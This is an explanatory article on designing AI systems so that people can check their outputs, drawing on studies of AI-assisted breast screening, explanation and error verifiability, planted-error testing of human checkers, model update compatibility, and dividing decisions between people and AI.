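# Designing AI systems so that people can check their outputs when the two see things differently

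## What it means for a person and an AI system to see things differently

Many AI systems give advice and leave the decision to a person. For example, a program marks a suspicious area on a scan or answers a question from a pile of documents, and a person, the checker, has to judge whether the output is right. This checking, or verification, ideally takes less work than producing the output did. It becomes difficult when the checker and the system have different information, or interpret the same information differently, because a disagreement doesn't by itself show which of them is wrong.

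Between February and October 2023, NHS Grampian, the health service in Aberdeen, ran an AI tool called Mia alongside its normal breast screening procedure, in which two people read every mammogram and a third decides if they differ. None of the three could see Mia's results. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (De Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports that, out of 10,889 women, Mia flagged 1,345 for further tests whom the readers had not. Two or three senior readers then looked at each of these cases again, with the regions Mia had marked as suspicious outlined in yellow. They called back 55 women, and 11 of them had cancer.

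Yvonne Cook, who had a routine mammogram in May 2023, was one of the women whose cancer was found this way. In the University of Aberdeen's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent*, she describes her tumour as "too small to be detected by the human eye". That is probably too strong, because Mia could not call anyone back by itself. The senior readers must have found something in the outlined area worth following up.

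In the other 1,290 cases the senior readers overruled Mia, usually within half a minute. Just over half the time, they did so because they saw no notable change from earlier mammograms, which Mia could not consider. Most of the remaining outlines contained benign features or calcified blood vessels. Nobody yet knows whether the readers were right every time, because the three-year follow-up that would reveal missed cancers is not available.

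### Where the differences come from

The readers in Aberdeen had images that Mia lacked, and different inputs are the most obvious cause of disagreement. *People and AI See Things Differently* (Amershi, Kamar and Kıcıman, 2019) gives examples of AI systems picking up things that people miss, and the reverse. Cameras can detect infrared light, and cars can carry radar. Researchers have given voice assistants commands by ultrasound, which people cannot hear. When Amazon's Alexa devices began laughing unprompted, the company found that they were detecting the command "Alexa, laugh" in rooms that seemed quiet. People who hear a siren understand that there is an emergency, but an automated assistant responds to one only if its developers have trained it to.

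A system can also receive exactly what the person receives and pick up something else in it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, built a deliberately bad example. They trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, which they chose so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further pictures the classifier answered "wolf" wherever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. A husky on snow therefore came out as a wolf. (Amershi and colleagues retell this the other way round, with snow as the mark of the husky.)

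Ribeiro and colleagues tested a classifier that told wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the picture. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. At first, ten students trusted the classifier and twelve mentioned snow as something it might be using. After the students saw which parts of each picture had driven the prediction, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. They saw the same pictures both times, so part of the change may come from the second look.

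Greater accuracy has not closed the gap between how people and image models see images. Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, found that models which beat people on overall accuracy still differ from them consistently in how they perceive images. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) reports a test in which people and models pick the odd one out of three images. When the differences were subtle and within a single category, all but one of the standard models scored between 46% and 58% for agreement with people. The ceiling was about 66%, because people's own answers vary. Models that the researchers had tuned towards human judgements did better, so training can narrow the gap.

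*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) compared the sentences that readers mark in a text with the sentences that models pick out. On a scale where zero is chance, two models from 2026 agreed with each other at 0.178 and two from 2024 at 0.056, while human readers agreed among themselves at about 0.04. The paper is a company's preprint, and part of the gap comes from the procedure, since the gap halved when the models had to choose sentences the way the readers' choices were sampled. A second model may therefore be a poor substitute for a second person, at least for judging what matters in a text.

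Even when a person and a system have both noticed the same facts, they may weigh them differently. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave language models pairs of web pages with opposite answers to questions such as whether aspartame causes cancer. The models of that time strongly favoured the page that was more plainly about the question. They favoured a page more often when it was given an opening line stating that it was about the question, while adding scientific references, which people look for, had a neutral or negative effect.

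Newer models can recognise an impossible statistic and still be swayed by it. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models a workplace conversation in which four sources offered conflicting estimates. In one version, a source backed its figure with a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide, far too narrow for its sample of 2,400 observations. When the models reviewed that claim alone, each caught the specific fault at least 95% of the time. When they had to combine the four estimates, impossible statistics increased a source's influence about 74% as much as valid statistics did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 noted in its reasoning that the interval looked suspicious but still gave the source significant weight. Precise numbers sway people too, but Pradhan and Goley, drawing on earlier psychology, argue that the effect breaks down once people recognise the precision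 as impossible.

Models also differ in how they use evidence about a source's reliability. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models two conflicting sources and their track records, then swapped the track records. Qwen3.8-27B identified the more reliable source 99.5% of the time, yet the swap had no net effect on its choices. GPT-6 Sol identified it every time, and its choice changed with every swap. The conflict stayed unresolved, so the test had no correct answer and neither model failed it. But a checker who assumes that a model will discount a source it can recognise as unreliable would be right about GPT-6 Sol and wrong about Qwen3.8-27B.

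### The 2019 proposal

Amershi and colleagues at Microsoft Research pictured human perception and AI perception as two overlapping circles. The overlap, or shared perception, is what both the person and the system can perceive, so it is where one can check the other. Their first principle is that designers should base the interaction between people and AI systems on this overlap. Their second is that when different perceptions lead to different conclusions, the system should be designed to make it easy for a person to verify its output.

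The two principles work together. A tumour detector may rely on patterns that no pathologist would notice, but it can present its finding as a heatmap over a slide that the pathologist can inspect. A car may locate objects with lidar, which measures distance by laser, and then highlight them on a display of the scene that the driver also sees. Mia's yellow outlines likewise marked its findings on the mammograms.

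Because people and machines are different, the hope is that they will seldom make the same mistakes. Amershi and colleagues cite a simulated partnership in breast cancer diagnosis that cut the human error rate by as much as 85%. That reduction depends on already knowing whose answer to follow in each case, which is most of the problem.

Amershi and colleagues name five obstacles to verification. The first two are that the checker may not have enough evidence, or enough time to use it. A radiologist reading an image usually has the time, while a driver taking over from an automated car may not. Trust is another obstacle, because people who misjudge what a system perceives will rely on it too much or too little. They mention drivers whose cars miss stationary objects and pilots who distrust systems that have better information than they do. They suggest a training period in which users learn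 a system's limits.

The fourth obstacle is keeping a model consistent across updates. A retrained model may make fewer mistakes overall and still fail on cases it used to get right, which are the cases its users have stopped checking. Even if it improves everywhere, people may keep distrusting it where they no longer need to. The experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows how large a change between models can be. Swapping the sources' track records moved GPT-5.4's choices by 6.3 percentage points and GPT-6 Sol's by 100, although both models always recognised the better source. Amershi and colleagues would let a model's use of inaudible sound or radar change between versions, provided that its behaviour still looks consistent to the user. This is sensible for a driver, who has to predict what the car will do, but riskier for an auditor, who may need to know that the basis of the output has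 changed.

Subjectivity is the last of the five. In some domains, people have little to check an AI system's output against. Nobody can observe the correct allocation of police patrols, and a court that detains a defendant never learns what that person would have done if free.

The right way to present evidence also depends on the domain. Amershi and colleagues name four things that vary: the need for summary, the need for deep understanding, the need for quick action, and the consequences of error. They add little beyond noting that people who must decide quickly may have to accept less detailed evidence. These needs can conflict. A driver wants one clear signal at once, while a mathematician checking a proof wants every step and may spend a week on it. Someone who asks for a summary hopes to avoid reading the original, but the evidence is in the original. In cancer screening, a missed tumour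 and a needless recall cause very different harms.

Microsoft's page for the paper lists it under a workshop on human-centred machine learning at CHI 2019, a conference on human-computer interaction. The six-page position paper proposes the two principles and a research agenda. It reports no experiment on whether systems that follow the principles lead to better decisions.

### Who is right and who prevails

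Testing the principles requires a way to count outcomes. Suppose an AI system and a person disagree about a case with a definite answer. The AI output is either right or wrong, and the checker either accepts or rejects it, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | The AI prevails: the checker accepts the output | The person prevails: the checker rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| **The output is right** | Correct acceptance | Under-reliance: a wrongful overturn |
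| **The output is wrong** | Over-reliance: a missed error | A catch |

Two rates summarise the table:

- Catch rate = wrong outputs that the checker rejects ÷ all wrong outputs
- Wrongful overturn rate = right outputs that the checker rejects ÷ all right outputs

Neither means much without the other. A checker who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate and also overturns every right answer.

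The Aberdeen figures don't yet show how many of the recommendations that the senior readers rejected were right. Mia's recommendation counts as right here only if the woman had cancer. The readers accepted 11 right recommendations and 44 wrong ones, and rejected 1,290 that could be either. If none of those 1,290 women had cancer, the readers' catch rate (the share of wrong recommendations they rejected) was about 97%, and their wrongful overturn rate (the share of right recommendations they rejected) was zero. If 11 of them did, the catch rate would still be about 97%, but the wrongful overturn rate would be 50%. The 50% figure is hypothetical, but it shows how a service that publishes only its catch rate could be discarding half of the system's correct warnings without anyone noticing.

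*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues against grading people by this kind of table. Suppose two loan applicants have identical records and the AI system gives identical advice on both, but one defaults and the other repays. If the checker follows the advice both times, the table counts one decision as appropriate and the other as over-reliance, though nobody could have told the two cases apart. Fok and Weld prefer to ask whether the checker relied on whichever party was more likely to be right, given what was known at the time. That standard is fairer for judging a person's conduct in a single case, but the table is still useful for comparing designs over many cases with known answers, as long as nobody reads each cell as praise or blame.

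Their other objection is more serious. If an AI system picks the right label for an image only 10% of the time, two people who can always tell whether it is right will each have a catch rate of 100%. When it is wrong, though, they have to label the image themselves. If one does this with 80% accuracy and the other with 50%, the first reaches the right label in 82% of cases (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8) and the second in 55%. The catch rate doesn't measure how well people find the right answer after rejecting a wrong one, so an evaluation should also report the accuracy of the final decisions.

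### Explaining an answer and showing that it is right

Designers often try to help people check a system's output by having the system explain itself. Fok and Weld distinguish between describing how the system reached its output and letting a person verify that the output is correct. Based on a body of experiments with explanations, they argue that only the second reliably helps with an individual decision.

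Suppose a person asks an AI system whether a maze has a route to the exit. If the system only answers that it does, the person must trust the answer or solve the maze. If the system draws the route, the person can check it by tracing the line. The drawn route is a certificate, which is evidence that lets a person confirm an answer much faster than they could find it. It can only prove that a route exists. If the drawn route runs through a wall, another route may still exist.

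Highlighting text lets a reader check an AI system's output in some tasks, but in others it only shows what influenced the output. If a system answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence saying so in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can confirm the answer from that sentence. If it calls a film review positive and highlights the phrases that most influenced that label, the reader still has to read the rest of the review to find out whether the critic liked the film.

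A certificate also doesn't have to describe how the system worked. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation of a single decision can misstate the system's reasoning and still be good enough, if it lets the checker confirm the answer. An accurate explanation may even mislead the checker. Highlighting the snow showed that the wolf classifier was unreliable, which helps anyone deciding whether to use it. But the classifier was right about eight of the ten pictures, so a checker who rejected every answer based on snow would have rejected correct ones, and the students had to look at the animal to check the answer for any one picture.

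Disclosing that AI was used does even less to show that the output is right. *Learning from AVA* (2026), a study of an AI tool for policy and development research, found that participants thought disclosure depended on context but regarded accuracy as non-negotiable. The tool therefore cites the page behind an answer and declines to answer some questions. A page citation can serve as a certificate if the page settles the matter. Mia's yellow outlines only showed the senior readers where to look, but it took further tests to establish which of the 55 women had cancer.

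## Measuring whether people can tell right outputs from wrong ones

A designer can only find out whether a yellow outline or a page citation is easy to check by testing it on the people who will use it. The first step is a baseline study, which measures how well these people judge the system's outputs before anyone changes the design. The designer gives them outputs already known to be right or wrong and records which ones they accept. Some of the outputs should show the answer alone. Otherwise, if the designer adds explanations and people judge 80% of outputs correctly, the designer cannot know whether they would have done as well without the explanations.

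Overall accuracy is a misleading measure of how well people tell right outputs from wrong ones. Suppose 10 of 100 outputs are wrong. A checker who accepts everything is 90% accurate but catches no errors. Another who catches 6 of the errors and wrongly overturns 9 of the 90 right outputs is only 87% accurate.

| | Accepts everything | Catches 6, overturns 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 87% |
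| Catch rate | 0% | 60% |
| Wrongful overturn rate | 0% | 10% |
| Wrong outputs that get through | 10 | 4 |

The first checker has the higher overall accuracy, even though accepting every output gives the same results as having no checker. Overall accuracy becomes more misleading as the system improves. If one output in 100 is wrong, accepting everything is 99% accurate, while the second checker, at the same two rates, would be just under 90% accurate. Which checker is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, and overall accuracy treats both kinds as equal.

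### Error verifiability

The catch rate and the wrongful overturn rate measure how well people judge, but not how much the evidence helped them. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of that help called error verifiability, which is how well a model's justification lets a reader tell whether its answer is correct. The justification is the reasoning or explanation that the user sees with the answer, excluding any hidden reasoning.

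The calculation needs two verdicts on each answer, one from a rater who sees only the question and the answer, and one from a rater who also sees the justification. The rater can be a person or another AI model. The first verdict sorts the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether the rater accepted it. The second verdict supplies a score for each group, which is the share of its answers that the rater judges correctly with the justification in view. Error verifiability is the plain average of the four scores:

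Error verifiability = (a + b + c + d) ÷ 4

The scores below come from 200 questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. The raters were AI models. Tulu 3.1 8B is a small open model, and DeepSeek-V3 is a much larger one.

| Group | The answer is | Verdict on the answer alone | Tulu 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Wrong | Accepted | 0.320 | 0.052 |
| b | Wrong | Rejected | 0.835 | 0.275 |
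| c | Right | Rejected | 0.494 | 0.932 |
| d | Right | Accepted | 0.941 | 0.995 |
| Average | | | 0.648 | 0.563 |

A good justification corrects a mistaken verdict in groups a and c, and only has to leave an already correct verdict unchanged in groups b and d.

Zhu and colleagues weight the groups equally so that raters can't score well simply by always agreeing with a model that is usually right. A rater who accepts every answer scores 0 in groups a and b and 1 in groups c and d, which averages 0.5 whatever the model's accuracy. Rejecting every answer or tossing a coin also averages 0.5. Equal weights also keep the easy answers, which the rater would have judged correctly anyway, from outweighing the hard ones.

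However, the average no longer shows how many errors people would miss in practice, because the groups differ in size. On these questions, DeepSeek-V3 was right 83% of the time and Tulu 63%. The share of errors a checker catches lies between the scores for groups a and b, depending on how many answers fall in each. For every 100 answers, a checker would miss between 12 and 16 of DeepSeek-V3's errors and between 6 and 25 of Tulu's, so the scores don't show which model would serve its users better. A team that uses the measure should report each group's size along with its score.

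Zhu and colleagues also asked 19 university students to judge answers to 40 competition mathematics problems, half of which the model had got wrong. Each student judged eight problems with the answer alone and eight others with the justification. They had no paper or calculator and at most four minutes per problem. Their accuracy was 0.836 with the answer alone and 0.809 with the justification. With 152 judgements in each condition, the difference is only four judgements, which is too few to show that justifications do harm, but there is no sign that they helped either.

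The students had all passed a test on problems of this kind, so they could often work out the answer without help. AI raters that had to reply without reasoning first couldn't solve the problems, and their scores rose from 0.550 to 0.848 when they saw the justification, because it supplied the working. A designer who tests an explanation only on experts may therefore conclude that it is useless when it would help novices a lot.

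### What made wrong answers easier to catch

Zhu and colleagues used AI models as raters, which let them test far more than 40 problems. They drew 200 questions from each of five benchmarks, two on mathematics and three on factual knowledge, and averaged the verdicts of three small models.

Zhu and colleagues first looked at post-training, the stages that turn a raw language model into an assistant. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, Tulu's accuracy rose from 0.324 to 0.882 over these stages. Its error verifiability rose from 0.737 to 0.854 after the first stage, in which the model imitates example answers, then fell to 0.823 after the second, in which it is trained on which of two answers is preferable. Among wrong answers that raters had accepted at first sight, the share they rejected after reading the justification fell from 0.717 to 0.602 in the second stage. Zhu and colleagues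 suspect that this training made all answers more fluent and so removed cues that something was wrong.

The paper concludes that post-training does not consistently improve verifiability, but this understates the improvement in its own figures. The post-trained model scores 0.05 to 0.13 higher than the base model in all eight combinations of model and benchmark reported in detail. Most of that gain comes from right answers, which became much easier to confirm. Post-training did little to make wrong answers easier to catch.

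More accurate models tended to have lower verifiability, as in the MMLU example, again because raters accepted their wrong answers. Part of this evidence is weak, because DeepSeek-V3 got 98.5% of the harder mathematics problems right and its scores for wrong answers there depend on about three questions. The pattern also holds on MMLU, where it made 33 errors. Llama 4 Maverick was an exception. It got 90% of the harder mathematics problems right and had the highest verifiability of the seven models, none of which is from 2026.

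The next step was to rewrite the justifications without changing the answers. Restyling meant turning the text into numbered steps, making it more formal or simplifying it. For cross-checking, a model compared the response with other responses to the same question and rewrote the justification to point out where they disagreed. For fact-checking, Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked each claim separately, and the rewritten text included a visible note on each claim it rated false or impossible to verify. The table shows the range of changes in error verifiability across three small models.

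| | School arithmetic | Competition mathematics | Academic knowledge (MMLU) | Questions that invite false answers (TruthfulQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restyling | −0.080 to −0.015 | −0.017 to +0.030 | 0 to +0.043 | −0.014 to +0.026 |
| Cross-checking against other samples | +0.027 to +0.083 | +0.024 to +0.061 | 0 to +0.036 | −0.069 to +0.007 |
| Outside fact-checking | Not tested | Not tested | +0.045 to +0.086 | +0.026 to +0.069 |

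Cross-checking works in mathematics because a slip in one calculation shows up as a disagreement with the others. For Tulu's arithmetic, it raised the rate at which raters rejected wrong answers they had first accepted from 42% to 61%. Factual claims offer no such check, since several samples can repeat the same false belief. For these claims, only the outside information helped consistently. But the fact-checker was a stronger model than those it checked, so a team with access to it might do better to ask it the question directly.

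Zhu and colleagues found that hedging made almost no difference. They ranked responses by the model's confidence, measured in three ways, and reworded the least confident ones to sound unsure. If confidence tracked correctness, hedging only some of the responses should have worked best. Usually the best result came from hedging all of them or none, and the gain was typically below 0.02. The models' confidence was a poor guide to which answers were wrong, so the hedges were misplaced.

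All of these comparisons depend on AI raters, whose agreement with the students was about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is moderate agreement, though Zhu and colleagues call it high. The raters also had time to reason when they saw the answer alone but not when they saw the justification, which may explain some of the lost verdicts. The scores are noisy too, since the paper's tables give the finished Tulu model 0.839, 0.788 and 0.757 on school arithmetic, a spread as wide as most of the gains from rewriting. The work covers only mathematics and factual questions, so a team building a tool for contracts or X-rays would have to run its own test.

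### Planting errors in a live system

In daily use nobody knows which outputs are wrong, so measuring the share of errors that people catch requires planting known ones. These should include both false alarms and problems the system fails to flag.

The Duolingo English Test, an online exam whose results inform university admissions and visa decisions, uses a detector that looks for typing patterns typical of copying out a text. Human proctors then review the footage. *Build AI Systems for Discernment, Not Approval* (Lee, 2026), a talk by an engineer who works on the exam's security, describes how the team tested the proctors. The team added made-up alerts to particular moments in past sessions where nobody had cheated, then presented the sessions to the proctors as ordinary work. The proctors upheld half of the false alerts, though they scored above 90% on the company's usual accuracy metrics.

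The team then changed the guidelines. Proctors now had to treat an alert as preliminary and find independent evidence in the footage before upholding it. They rejected 71% of the false alerts instead of 50%, but also 13% of the genuine ones instead of 9%. If all mistakes count equally, the change helps only when more than 16% of alerts are false (at that point, 0.21 × 16 equals 0.04 × 84). Lee gives the detector's false-positive rate as 1%, but that can't be compared directly with the 16% because a false-positive rate is normally a share of honest sessions, not of alerts. If 20 of 1,000 test takers copied and the detector caught them all, it would also flag about 10 honest people, and a third of its alerts would be false.

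The comparison has weaknesses. The team ran the two versions one after the other and did not assign proctors to them at random, so something else may have changed in between. The made-up alerts also appeared only on sessions that the detector had passed, whereas a natural false alarm comes with unusual typing and may be harder for proctors to dismiss.

Airports have planted threats for much longer. Their X-ray machines insert recorded images of bombs, guns and knives into the pictures of passengers' bags. When a screener reports something, the machine immediately shows whether it was planted. If it was, the screener has to inspect the bag again without the planted image. Any team that plants errors should likewise have people recheck the case without the planted error, because it can distract them from a real one.

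In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analyzed almost 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners, but only when the images were hard enough to keep the average detection rate below 90%. The scores also predicted how screeners did in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. That matters because planted items often look artificial, and in an earlier survey at one airport, screeners thought about a third of the images were unrealistic.

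A reliability of 0.7 is enough to compare groups. For decisions about individuals, such as who needs retraining, Buser and colleagues cite a recommendation of at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. Their data followed a standard formula for how reliability grows with the length of a test. If a test has reliability *r*, one that is *k* times as long has reliability *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). If reliability is 0.7 with 100 planted images per screener, it takes about 170 images per screener to reach 0.8 and about 390 to reach 0.9.

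At the airport's planting rate of 2.9%, a screener would have to check about 3,400 bags to see even 100 planted images. Someone who reviews 50 AI outputs a day would need about 14 working weeks to see 100 planted errors at that rate. A small team won't have enough data to rank its staff, so it should pool its results and use them to judge the design.

This airport's method records whether the screener found the planted item, but not how often the same person raised the alarm over a harmless bag. To measure how often people overturn correct outputs, the team also needs to include outputs it knows are correct alongside the planted errors.

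Planting errors also changes how people check. People miss more targets when targets are rare, and airports plant threats partly to counteract this. A catch rate measured with planted errors may therefore overstate the share of errors people catch when none are planted. Planting too many false alarms can have the opposite effect, because people who experience many false alarms may start to ignore the alarms, as Huegli (2021) notes in *Automation Reliability, Human–Machine System Performance, and Operator Compliance*. It is safer to plant few false alarms and to tell checkers soon afterwards which ones were planted, so that they don't blame the system for them.

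The checkers' form can also distort the data. Duolingo's system once asked whether to flag a session because it had detected headphones. A proctor who saw a hearing aid would answer no to protect the test taker, and the log would record a detection error even though the system had picked out the right object. Lee recommends asking separately whether the detection was correct and whether there was a violation. Logging should also continue after approval, since a user who accepts a text and then deletes most of it has in effect rejected it.

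Evaluators need to record how long each check takes as well as its verdict. Suppose a task takes ten minutes by hand and a check takes four, and the checker rejects 15 of 100 outputs, like the second checker in the opening example. Redoing the rejected ones adds an average of 1.5 minutes per case, for a total of 5.5. If richer evidence lengthens the check to nine minutes, the total rises to 10.5, and doing the task by hand would be faster. The extra evidence would then be worthwhile only if it raised the catch rate.

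Teams should report results for experts and novices separately. If an explanation raises novices' accuracy by ten points but distracts experts and lowers theirs by ten, a team with equal numbers of each will see an average effect of zero and may remove an explanation that its novices need.

### Repeating the test after each model update

Amershi and colleagues warned that a better model may fail on cases its users have stopped checking. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor using a system that predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. The doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. Its replacement is 98% accurate, but its mistakes are on elderly patients.

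Bansal and colleagues built a game in which paid online workers decided whether objects were defective. An AI partner recommended an answer and was right 80% of the time. Players who accepted its answer earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 if it was wrong. They could instead have the computer work out the true answer, which earned nothing. Accepting every recommendation would also earn nothing on average, so to make money, players had to discover where the partner failed, for instance on blue squares.

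After 75 of the 150 rounds, some players received an update that raised the partner's accuracy from 80% to 85%. When the new version failed only on some of the objects the old one had got wrong, such as small blue squares, players earned more. When it failed on objects the old version had got right, they earned less than players who had kept the old version. They eventually adapted, but they found out after every round whether they had been right. A doctor or a proctor may wait months for that information, or never get it, so relearning could take much longer in practice.

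Developers can look for this problem before they release an update. Bansal and colleagues define a compatibility score:

Compatibility = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version got right

An update's compatibility score is the share of cases the old model got right that the new model also gets right. A score of 1 means that the update introduces no new errors. In one experiment, researchers trained simple models on 200 examples and then on 5,000, using data on reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital. The larger training set always produced a better model overall, but compatibility ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. At 0.40, the new model fails on 60% of the cases that the old one got right.

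Retraining with a different objective can reduce the damage from an update. The usual objective penalises all errors alike, whether or not the old version also made them. Bansal and colleagues add a second penalty, with an adjustable weight, for errors on examples the old version got right. In their experiments, a moderate weight made updates more compatible and reduced accuracy only a little, while pushing the compatibility score close to 1 reduced accuracy noticeably more.

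Even a compatible update needs a new round of planted errors. The compatibility test identifies the ones to use, which are cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Experienced checkers are most likely to miss these. Planting them in the first weeks after a release tests whether people have noticed the change, and feedback on each one helps them learn it.

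## Deciding who judges first and who settles a disagreement

A team that has measured its checkers' catch rate and wrongful overturn rate can work out whether their checking is worth having. Each error they catch avoids a loss, and each right output they overturn causes one. Averaged over all outputs, checking pays when:

(share wrong × catch rate × loss from a missed error) − (share right × wrongful overturn rate × loss from a wrongful overturn) > cost of checking

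For the checker who caught 6 of the 10 wrong outputs in a batch of 100 and overturned 9 of the 90 right ones, the left side is 0.06 times the loss from a missed error minus 0.09 times the loss from a wrongful overturn. Even free checking would pay only if a missed error cost more than 1.5 times as much as a wrongful overturn. If a missed error costs £100 and a wrongful overturn £20, each check is worth £4.20 (£6.00 − £1.80), so a team that spends £5 of staff time on each check loses money.

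This condition gets harder to meet as the system improves. If only one output in 100 is wrong and the checker's two rates stay the same, a missed error has to be more than 16.5 times as harmful as a wrongful overturn.

When there are more than two possible answers, people may reject a wrong output without finding the right one, as in Fok and Weld's image-labelling example. If they find the right answer for only 80% of the errors they catch, the gain from catching errors shrinks by a fifth. The losses also depend on the output, so a screening service should do the calculation separately for "no cancer" and "possible cancer".

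The condition compares checking with accepting every output, but a team could also leave the AI out, divide the cases between the AI and staff, or have people judge without seeing the AI's answer.

### How AI advice usually performs

In most arrangements that researchers have tested, the AI advises and a person decides. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combinations did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

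The results depended heavily on whether the people or the AI were more accurate. When the people were, the combination did better than either alone, and 0.46 standard deviations better than the people. Adding a person to a more accurate AI made the results 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI's own.

One set of experiments in the analysis shows both patterns. Both tasks used the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. They didn't test this, but it is plausible, since someone who does little better than guessing has little basis for checking the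 AI's answer.

More recent systems show the same shortfall. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. Across 171 results that also measured the AI working alone, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. Experiments that gave people and the AI separate parts of a task had better results, but they may have differed in other ways too. The researchers also checked only 30 papers by hand at each automated stage.

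Both analyses use whichever performs better alone, people or the AI, as the standard for comparison. A team can't know which that is until it has tested both, so a baseline study should measure how accurate each is without the other.

### Letting the AI decide the cases it is sure of

An AI system may be better than people on some cases and worse on others. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) develops a method for dividing the cases between the two. The method requires the AI to be calibrated, which means its stated probabilities match how often it is right. If it gives each of 100 statements an 80% chance of being true, about 80 should be true.

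Let *x* be the AI's probability that a statement is true. Anyone who follows the AI will be right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. Let *V*(*x*) be the probability that people classify the statement correctly when they see *x* and decide for themselves. The AI should decide wherever following it is more accurate than *V*(*x*), and people should decide the rest. At *x* = 0.9, following the AI gives 90% accuracy, so the AI should decide if people who see that figure are right less than 90% of the time. Real people often do worse than the AI, though they never would if they made ideal use of its probability and their own knowledge.

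To estimate *V*(*x*), Agarwal and colleagues ran an online experiment in July 2024 with 1,501 people, who each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. Each statement came with a link to a Google search and an estimate of the probability that it was true from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had no internet access. People earned a bonus for each correct answer. They were right 73.5% of the time, and would have been right 73.3% of the time if they had always followed the AI.

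Although these totals are similar, the results differed greatly between cases. When the AI put the chance at 50%, people were right 62% of the time, while following the AI would have been no better than a coin toss. When it put the chance below 33% or above 69%, people would have done better to follow it.

In September 2024 the researchers tested five arrangements on new participants. For comparison, the table also shows the AI's accuracy when it worked alone. The times are averages over all statements, including those the AI decided.

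| Who decides | What people see | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | No AI probability | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People | The AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People | One of three levels of probability | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| AI | – | 73.3% | None |
| AI if confident, otherwise people | No AI probability for the statement | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI if confident, otherwise people | The AI's probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

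Dividing the cases gave the highest accuracy and took less than half the human time. Showing people the AI's probability on the uncertain cases made almost no difference, because a figure near 50% is little help. When a person has to make every decision, the AI's probability is worth showing, and showing it as one of three levels worked as well as giving the exact figure.

People did worse than the AI on its confident cases mainly because they trusted their own information too much. In the July experiment, 29% of the statements that participants called definitely false were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that accuracy would have risen by 2.2 percentage points if people had made ideal use of the available information. They estimate that correcting only people's overconfidence would have added 1.7 points, while correcting only their distrust of the AI would have added 0.1.

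Professionals may behave differently from amateurs. In earlier research, radiologists gave the AI too little weight but were not overconfident in their own readings. Amateurs may therefore benefit most from seeing how often they are wrong, and professionals from seeing how often the AI is right.

An August 2026 revision of the paper estimates what would change with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model from mid-2026. With web search, the model classified 86.4% of the statements correctly. The best division would still give people 13.9% of the statements, compared with 45.5% for GPT-4o, but people would add only about 0.4 percentage points to the accuracy of the AI alone, compared with 2.3 points. If people made every decision while seeing the newer model's probability, accuracy would be 83.0%, lower than the model's own.

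The researchers did not run this comparison with people, but assumed that people would respond to a probability from the new model as they had to the same probability from GPT-4o. They also examined 20 of the new model's supposed errors and found that 12 came from statements with wrong or ambiguous labels, so the model's true accuracy is probably above 86.4%.

All of these figures weight every mistake equally. A team that considers one kind of mistake worse would need to include the loss from each kind in its calculation, which would change the cases it hands to people.

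### Bringing in a tie-breaker

If the AI decides its confident cases alone, nobody looks at them. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) propose that a person and the AI each judge every case without knowing what the other concluded. If they agree, their answer stands, and if not, a second person, the tie-breaker, decides.

The researchers compared the tie-breaker arrangement with AI advice in 10 existing datasets, covering tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, recognising deepfakes and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. They took judgements that people had made without AI and calculated the result for every pair of first judge and tie-breaker. The tie-breaker arrangement was more accurate than AI advice in all 10 datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. Where the advice came with an explanation, the tie-breaker arrangement did better in 11 of 16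 comparisons. It did worse in three, all from a hotel-review task in which unaided people were right only 51% of the time.

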